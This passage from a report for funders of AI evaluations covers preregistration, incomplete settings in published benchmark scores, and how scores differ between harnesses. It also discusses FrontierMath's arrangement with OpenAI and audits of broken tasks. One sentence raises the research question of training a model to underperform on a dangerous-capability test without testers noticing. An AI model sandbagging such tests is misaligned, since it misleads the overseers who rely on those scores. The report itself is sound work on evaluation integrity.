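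Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. Benefits are harder to show against effective older drugs than against placebos, but placebos were about equally common in both periods. Industry involvement was widespread after 2000, which should have made positive results more common. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

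Every trial in one group is older than every trial in the other, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference in results, including a shortage of promising new heart drugs. Many of the later trials were also registered late. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Registering a trial years after it began can still stop investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the original design, and the investigators may already have fixed their main outcome in a private protocol.

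A funder could isolate the effect of preregistration by randomly choosing half its grantees and requiring them to preregister. Outside engineers would then rerun each project's main results without knowing whether it was preregistered. The funder would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of faulty results from 40% to 20%. No single funder of AI evaluations is likely to have that many soon.

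### Departures from the plan

Preregistration restrains a team only if somebody compares the plan with the report, and that can be hard. Van den Akker and colleagues started with 259 papers containing preregistered studies and excluded 51, about one in five, mainly because they could not find a registered hypothesis and its statistical result in the text. The result may have been in a table, or the plan may have been vague, so the exclusions don't prove that anyone hid anything. But a programme officer with an hour to check a paper would have the same trouble.

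Their own study also departed from its plan, ending up with a sample of 193 instead of the registered 210. They explain 15 of the 17 losses: 12 papers appeared in journals that their citation database did not cover, one study had no usable result, another turned out to be a Registered Report, and for one paper the database held only a correction. They don't account for the other two. Most departures are probably about as harmless as these. The departures that should worry a funder are those made after the team has seen which way the result is going.

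*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* handles a more awkward case well, in which the researchers had already finished three of the training runs they meant to use when they froze their plan on 3 October 2026. The plan discloses this and lists those three runs separately from the ten that followed, so readers can give the later runs more weight.

### How many AI evaluations are preregistered

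Few AI evaluations seem to be preregistered, but the most quoted figure is easy to misread. It appears in a 2026 application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Falsify, an Estonian company, wants up to $25,000 to develop software that time-stamps an AI test's pass mark before the test is run. Its application says the *Evaluation Cards* project found the preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

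*Evaluation Cards* reports that the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark in its collection, but this does not show that no plans existed. The project collects what people publish about results. It deliberately leaves decisions made before a run to other systems, such as the PREP-Eval procedure, and lists links to those systems as future work. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also empty for all 635, although every benchmark is either maintained or not, so an empty field can simply mean that the information is missing.

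Private plans would not show up there either. An assurance firm told the applicant that its assessments already set the criteria before testing, which the applicant calls the strongest objection so far. Carro and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute also preregisters evaluations. Still, the empty field shows that a reader who starts from a published score has no easy way to find any plan that exists.

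The applicant's count is more informative, though the applicant is a company selling a remedy. Singapore runs a scheme for testing AI products that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The applicant read all 29 published case studies and could work out the rule for passing in only three. Even in those three, readers would have to trust that the rule was set before the result was known.

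Researchers who preregister AI work tend to be studying evaluation itself. *Frontier Lag* registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and fixed in advance how it would describe each possible finding. Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and preregistered too. These researchers were careful and already cared about the problem, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if a funder required 20 reluctant engineering teams to preregister.

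### Which faults a registered plan catches

Preregistration limits one kind of error, in which a team chooses what to report based on the results. Kaur similarly separates the problems in safety tests that preregistration addresses from those that need other remedies. Registering the harm categories, sampling and decision rule stops a company from reframing a result afterwards, while private test sets address saturation and independent evaluators address conflicts of interest. The table applies this reasoning to the faults described in earlier sections.

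| Fault | What a registered plan does | What works better, or is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| The team reports only its best prompt or harness | Exposes it, if the team must report everything it registered | Fresh tasks, or the next model |
| The team drops tasks after seeing the scores | Prevents it, if the plan has an exclusion rule | Reviewers who don't know the scores |
| A company moves its pass mark | Exposes it | A third party that holds the original |
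| The scoring rejects correct work or accepts tricks | Nothing | Outside engineers who attempt the tasks |
| The tasks measure the wrong ability | Very little, unless a reviewer reads the plan critically | Design review |
| Tasks leak into training data | Nothing | Private tasks |

Preregistration can lock in a mistake. Suppose an agent can do half of this kind of work, but four of the 40 software tasks have checks that reject every correct repair. The agent will solve about 18 of the 36 sound tasks and none of the broken ones, so a team that follows its plan will report about 45% instead of 50%. Reruns will give roughly the same result. If the plan includes a rule for finding and removing broken tasks without looking at the scores, the team can correct the result to 18 out of 36 and explain why. Without such a rule, a scrupulous team may feel obliged to publish a number it knows is wrong.

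The value of a preregistered plan therefore depends on what the team will claim. If the main result is a comparison, such as "our harness beats the standard one", selective reporting is probably the biggest threat, and the funder should insist on a plan. For a new benchmark, broken tasks may be a bigger threat, as they were in τ-bench. If the budget is tight, the software team's funder should pay first for outsiders to attempt the tasks. Writing a plan takes the team only a few days, so the funder will rarely have to choose between the two.

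## Can outsiders check an evaluation once it is done?

Choosing carefully, asking for a plan and paying in stages all depend on someone later finding out whether the finished work was sound. Otherwise a funder never learns which reviewers to trust or which teams deserve a second grant, and people keep using scores that may be wrong.

Outsiders can check a finished evaluation in three ways. They can run the same model on the same tasks in the same harness and see whether they get the same score. They can change the harness or the model and see whether the conclusion still holds. Or they can audit the tasks, along with the answers or automatic checks that decide what counts as correct.

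| Check | Faults it can expose | Common obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, tasks and harness | A lucky run, a misreported figure, an unstated setting | The company has withdrawn the model, the report omits settings, or the run costs too much |
| Another harness or model | A conclusion that depends on one set-up | Outsiders have no access to the model, or its maker keeps the harness private |
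| Audit of tasks and answers | Wrong answers, ambiguous instructions, scoring that accepts tricks | The tasks are private or dangerous, and qualified experts are expensive |

When a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the exact test. The software team could keep part of its work repeatable by including at least one model whose files anyone can download, because outsiders can still run it years later.

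Cost varies widely with the kind of task. At $1,000 a task, one pass through the 40 software tasks costs $40,000. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, caps each attempt at one million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one attempt at each of its 326 private problems would cost at most $3,260. Outsiders could easily afford that, but Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, does not publish those problems.

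Tests of weapons knowledge are even harder for outsiders to check, because publishing the tasks might help an attacker. A funder can ask a government testing institute to audit the tests, but the public has to trust the institute's findings.

Some companies also refuse outsiders access to the model. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving offered to pay for research on ways around this, such as secure enclaves (sealed hardware that hides what it is processing) and zero-knowledge proofs (which prove the result of a calculation cryptographically without revealing its inputs). With these, a company could prove its model's score without handing over the model. The funder acknowledged that this would take significant breakthroughs. It also listed as an open question how to verify models that use outside tools, as agents do.

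### How much of the public record can outsiders rerun?

In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* reported an audit of published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The scores came from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that collects results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. The researchers sorted about 102,000 results from 30 organisations into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For each combination, they checked whether the database held the most basic settings needed for a rerun.

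For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for only two settings, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent result included the two extra items.

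The audit set a low standard. It didn't require the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the hardware, so a result could pass and still be impossible to repeat exactly. But an empty field doesn't prove that the tester never published the setting, which may be in an appendix that the database's import software did not read. Some models also don't let testers set a temperature. The 96.5% is therefore a good measure of what a reader can find in one place, but it probably overstates how much testers leave out.

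Stronger evidence comes from a narrower comparison of 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the model's developer and an independent tester had reported results. The developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the independent results included 16.6% of them on average. Both sets went through the same database, but independent testers may more often use software that exports its settings automatically.

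The audit also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Results reported only by the developer were far more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Developers tend to advertise their agents' scores, so results from a second party would be most useful on agent benchmarks.

When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Three organisations scored GPT-5 on a set of 500 mathematics questions, and their results ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

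Some of these disagreements may not be real. The project's software has to recognise when two differently named tests are the same, and in a check of 200 benchmark names it was right 77.4% of the time. One of the project's examples of a disagreement is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so a gap that large could mean that they tested different models. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance, and on a benchmark of 40 tasks, 5% is only two tasks. Still, a funder should assume that nobody will rerun a new benchmark's results unless someone pays for it.

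Having complete files doesn't guarantee that outsiders can reproduce a published score. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* reports that released versions of the models it studied scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published figures when its researchers ran them with the models' own code.

### The same model with different scores

Two careful testers can still publish very different scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could run Python code, while the same model scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (April 2025) reported another discrepancy over the larger o3 model's score.

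The clearest example of a harness effect is in the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare companies.

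Both scores are valid because they measure different things. The first helps people choose between models tested under equal conditions. The second shows what Astra can do with its maker's help, which usually matters more in a test of dangerous abilities. A funder can ask a team to report scores from both a common harness and the strongest harness the team can find.

Scoring choices can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the results. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Quoting only one of the three would give a very misleading impression of how much was known.

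Outsiders can settle disputes about scoring without rerunning the models if the team has saved the models' outputs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* compared two systems that extract relationships between people, places and other things from documents. Under the original answer key, the gap in scores between relationships stated in a single sentence and those spread over several was clearly larger for one system than for the other. Under a published revision of the key, in which annotators had added missing answers, this difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. The systems' predictions were the same in both cases, and rescoring them needed only an ordinary processor. These were small specialised models rather than agents, but an outsider could use the same approach to apply a new scoring rule to the software team's saved runs without paying $40,000 to repeat them.

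### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath shows how a funder's rights over a benchmark can obstruct checks on it. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month OpenAI used it to demonstrate o3, which solved just over 25% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

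Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch's first public disclosure did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

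Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent. An Epoch contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most people thought the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch staff replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

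Nobody could test that promise when OpenAI announced o3's score, because Epoch did not finish a held-out set until later. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in the first three tiers of difficulty, but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

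| Model and tier | Problems OpenAI has solutions to | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% solved (5 of 28) | 50% solved (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |

Epoch saw no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had overfitted, meaning that it had learned OpenAI's copy of the problems instead of how to solve problems of that kind. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch found no statistically significant difference in either comparison between problems OpenAI had seen and problems it had not. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

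These results are reassuring, but the comparison could miss a modest leak. In Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, Epoch would need about 390 problems in each part, more than the whole benchmark contains. The Tier 4 results also suggest that the held-out problems were easier, which can hide a leak. Epoch could measure the difference in difficulty by testing other companies' models, which should have had no advantage on either part. Choosing the held-out problems at random from the start would be simpler.

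Holding back only the solutions gives less protection than holding back the whole problem. OpenAI has the text of every Tier 1–3 problem, so it could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions were held back. Any company could also save problems that testers send to its servers, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### What happened when people audited the tasks

For a year and a half, the argument over FrontierMath was about who could see the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12.

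Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". It reported that the models ranked in much the same order on the new version but all scored higher. Claude Fable 5, which led at the time, solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4.

The errors may also have hidden how close models were to the highest achievable score. If every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 had rejected the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the first version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% might then have been most of the achievable score. Some of the faults may have been milder, so the real maximum was probably higher.

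Expert authors and reviewers had missed these errors, and because the problems were private, hardly anyone else could look for them. Strong models helped expose some of them. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two problems and gave several models credit for answers it had previously marked wrong. A weak model can't help find such errors because its answers would be wrong whether or not the answer key was correct. Funders therefore have a reason to pay for a second audit a year or two after publication, when better models can help identify suspicious answers in the key.

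OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks found similar problems in tasks that anyone can read. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found flawed tests in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate may not hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed. The 82 tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the full set is flawed, though the total could be higher. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks, or roughly 220, were broken.

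An audit that starts from the tasks models failed mostly finds tests that are too strict. It rarely finds tasks that models pass without doing the work, which inflate scores and worry funders at least as much. An auditor who picks tasks at random can estimate how common both faults are. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen tasks were broken, the true share of broken tasks in the evaluation would probably be between about 21% and 39%, regardless of how models scored on them.

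Some newer benchmarks use unsolved problems, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its Open Problems benchmark includes only unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove each one. Auditors only have to check that the Lean version states the intended problem, which is much less work than solving it. This approach suits mathematics and perhaps some programming, but no program can confirm that an agent's email is persuasive.

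### What a tested developer can credibly assess

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and audited two software benchmarks that developers, including OpenAI, use to compare their models. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. Epoch approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. Arrangements like these will keep appearing because AI companies have the money and need good tests.

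A developer's assessment is most believable when it goes against the company's interest or when others can check it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which cast doubt on scores companies had advertised. Critics can still say that OpenAI excused its own models' failures by blaming the tests. But the tasks are public, so any engineer can open one of the 82 and see whether its tests require something the instructions never mentioned.

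A developer's score on a test it owns is the least believable kind of assessment. OpenAI ran o3 on FrontierMath itself and got 25%, using problems it owned, before there was a held-out set. It may have done nothing wrong, but it had no way to show that. Its later models have done well on problems it had never seen, and by June 2026 a rival's model was leading the benchmark, so there is little sign that paying for the test skewed the ranking. These are good reasons to trust Epoch's later results, but outsiders still cannot tell from them how OpenAI got the original 25%.

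A company wants its model to score high in mathematics but low on a test of weapons knowledge. Coefficient Giving notes that developers have incentives to downplay their models' risks, and its call also asked how easily someone could train a model to do worse on a danger test without testers noticing. A developer that pays for and runs its own danger test should therefore expect doubts about whether it tried hard enough.

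Rerunning a test cannot reveal bias in the choice of subject. A company that expects its next model to excel at mathematics gains from paying for a mathematics test, even if every problem is sound and the scoring is honest. Funders with no model on the leaderboard can correct for this by paying for tests of abilities that companies would rather not publicise. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. The grant makes Epoch depend heavily on one donor with its own views about AI risk, but Epoch doesn't have to score that donor's products.

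A developer that wants outsiders to trust a test it pays for can agree to stricter terms than OpenAI's. The evaluator should be free to name the sponsor from the first day, including to the people writing the tasks, and to show private tasks to auditors. The developer should not see the tasks or solutions in a randomly chosen part of the test, and the evaluator should run the tests behind any published score. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset. A developer may refuse to pay for tasks it can't see, but the evaluator can sell it some tasks and pay for the rest from other sources.

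### What to ask for before paying

Outsiders can't easily recover records that a team never kept. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an eight-year project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers but managed to repeat only 50. Just 2% of the studies had open data, and none came with a protocol detailed enough to follow. A funder can best prevent this before awarding a grant, while it can still arrange the money, records and rights that a later check will need.

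The table gives rough costs for the 40 software tasks, assuming $100 an hour and $1,000 for each run of a task. These costs would be in addition to the $400,000 grant.

| Request | Extra cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| An independent audit of all 40 tasks | $32,000 | Auditors may have the same blind spots as the team |
| Saved logs of every run | $4,000 | Logs can reveal private tasks |
| Ten held-out tasks | Nothing, but outsiders see only 30 tasks | Outsiders can't correct tasks they can't see |
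| A named maintainer for two more years | $19,200 | People change jobs |
| A second team to rerun the main result | $48,000 | The result may not interest anyone by then |

The audit allows eight hours for each task, which is too short to do a four-day repair but enough for an engineer to study the instructions and automatic checks and read what several models did. The funder should choose the auditors and include at least one professional tester from outside AI research, so that the auditors are less likely to share the team's assumptions.

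An audit can find flaws even when a team has already paid people to check its tasks. SWE-bench Verified had been checked this way, and OpenAI still found 82 flawed tasks. An audit also lets the team repair its benchmark. Epoch corrected 135 of the 147 faulty FrontierMath problems and removed the other 12. A funder that pays for an audit should therefore set aside money for repairs too.

Organising the saved logs and removing personal details takes only about a week. The logs should include every output, the settings and the exact version of the scoring code. The team can publish the logs for its public tasks and give the rest to the funder or a government tester. Some companies hide part of a model's reasoning, so even these logs will have gaps.

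The funder should open the files before it makes the last payment, because a rule requiring researchers to share them achieves very little alone. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 study of an economics journal that required authors to share their data. Only 68 of the 266 papers covered by the rule had an entry in the archive, and researchers could reproduce the results of 14 of 62 empirical studies.

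A held-out set protects against contamination, but on a small benchmark it detects contamination poorly. With 30 public tasks and ten private ones, a model's two scores would have to differ by about 37 points to rule out chance. The private tasks are more useful as a fresh test for later models. To address the objection that errors in private tasks go uncorrected, the team could give the tasks to the auditors and publish them after a year. Replacing all ten would then cost another $100,000 at the team's price, which is worthwhile only if people still use the benchmark.

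The earlier payment schedule covered one year of repairs. Paying a maintainer to work on the benchmark one day a month for two more years would cost $19,200. The maintainer named in the grant agreement may take another job, so the agreement should also name a successor organisation and allow anyone to copy and correct the code. The funder can pay for maintenance one year at a time and stop if nobody uses the benchmark.

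Having a second team rerun the evaluation is the most expensive request, because one pass through the tasks costs $40,000 and two weeks of an engineer's time costs another $8,000. The team should do this soon after the main run, before the company withdraws the model. A single rerun of 40 tasks is also noisy. If each task were a coin toss, two properly conducted runs could differ by about 22 points by chance. The funder and both teams should therefore agree beforehand what difference would count as a failure, and compare results task by task.

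A funder could offer a bounty for beating a published score. Coefficient Giving listed this idea for the scores companies report. It suits tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer may not have tried hard enough to get a high score. It would not catch inflated scores, because nobody earns the bounty by getting a lower one.

Together, the five requests would add about $103,000, or 26%, to the cost of the grant. A funder with $4 million could pay for about eight benchmarks on these terms instead of ten, and some would reasonably prefer ten. If money is short, the audit and the logs should come first, because they add only 9% to the cost and remain useful after every model in the original test has been withdrawn. A funder can hold back the money for a second team until a government or company starts to rely on the scores, although the original model may be unavailable by then.
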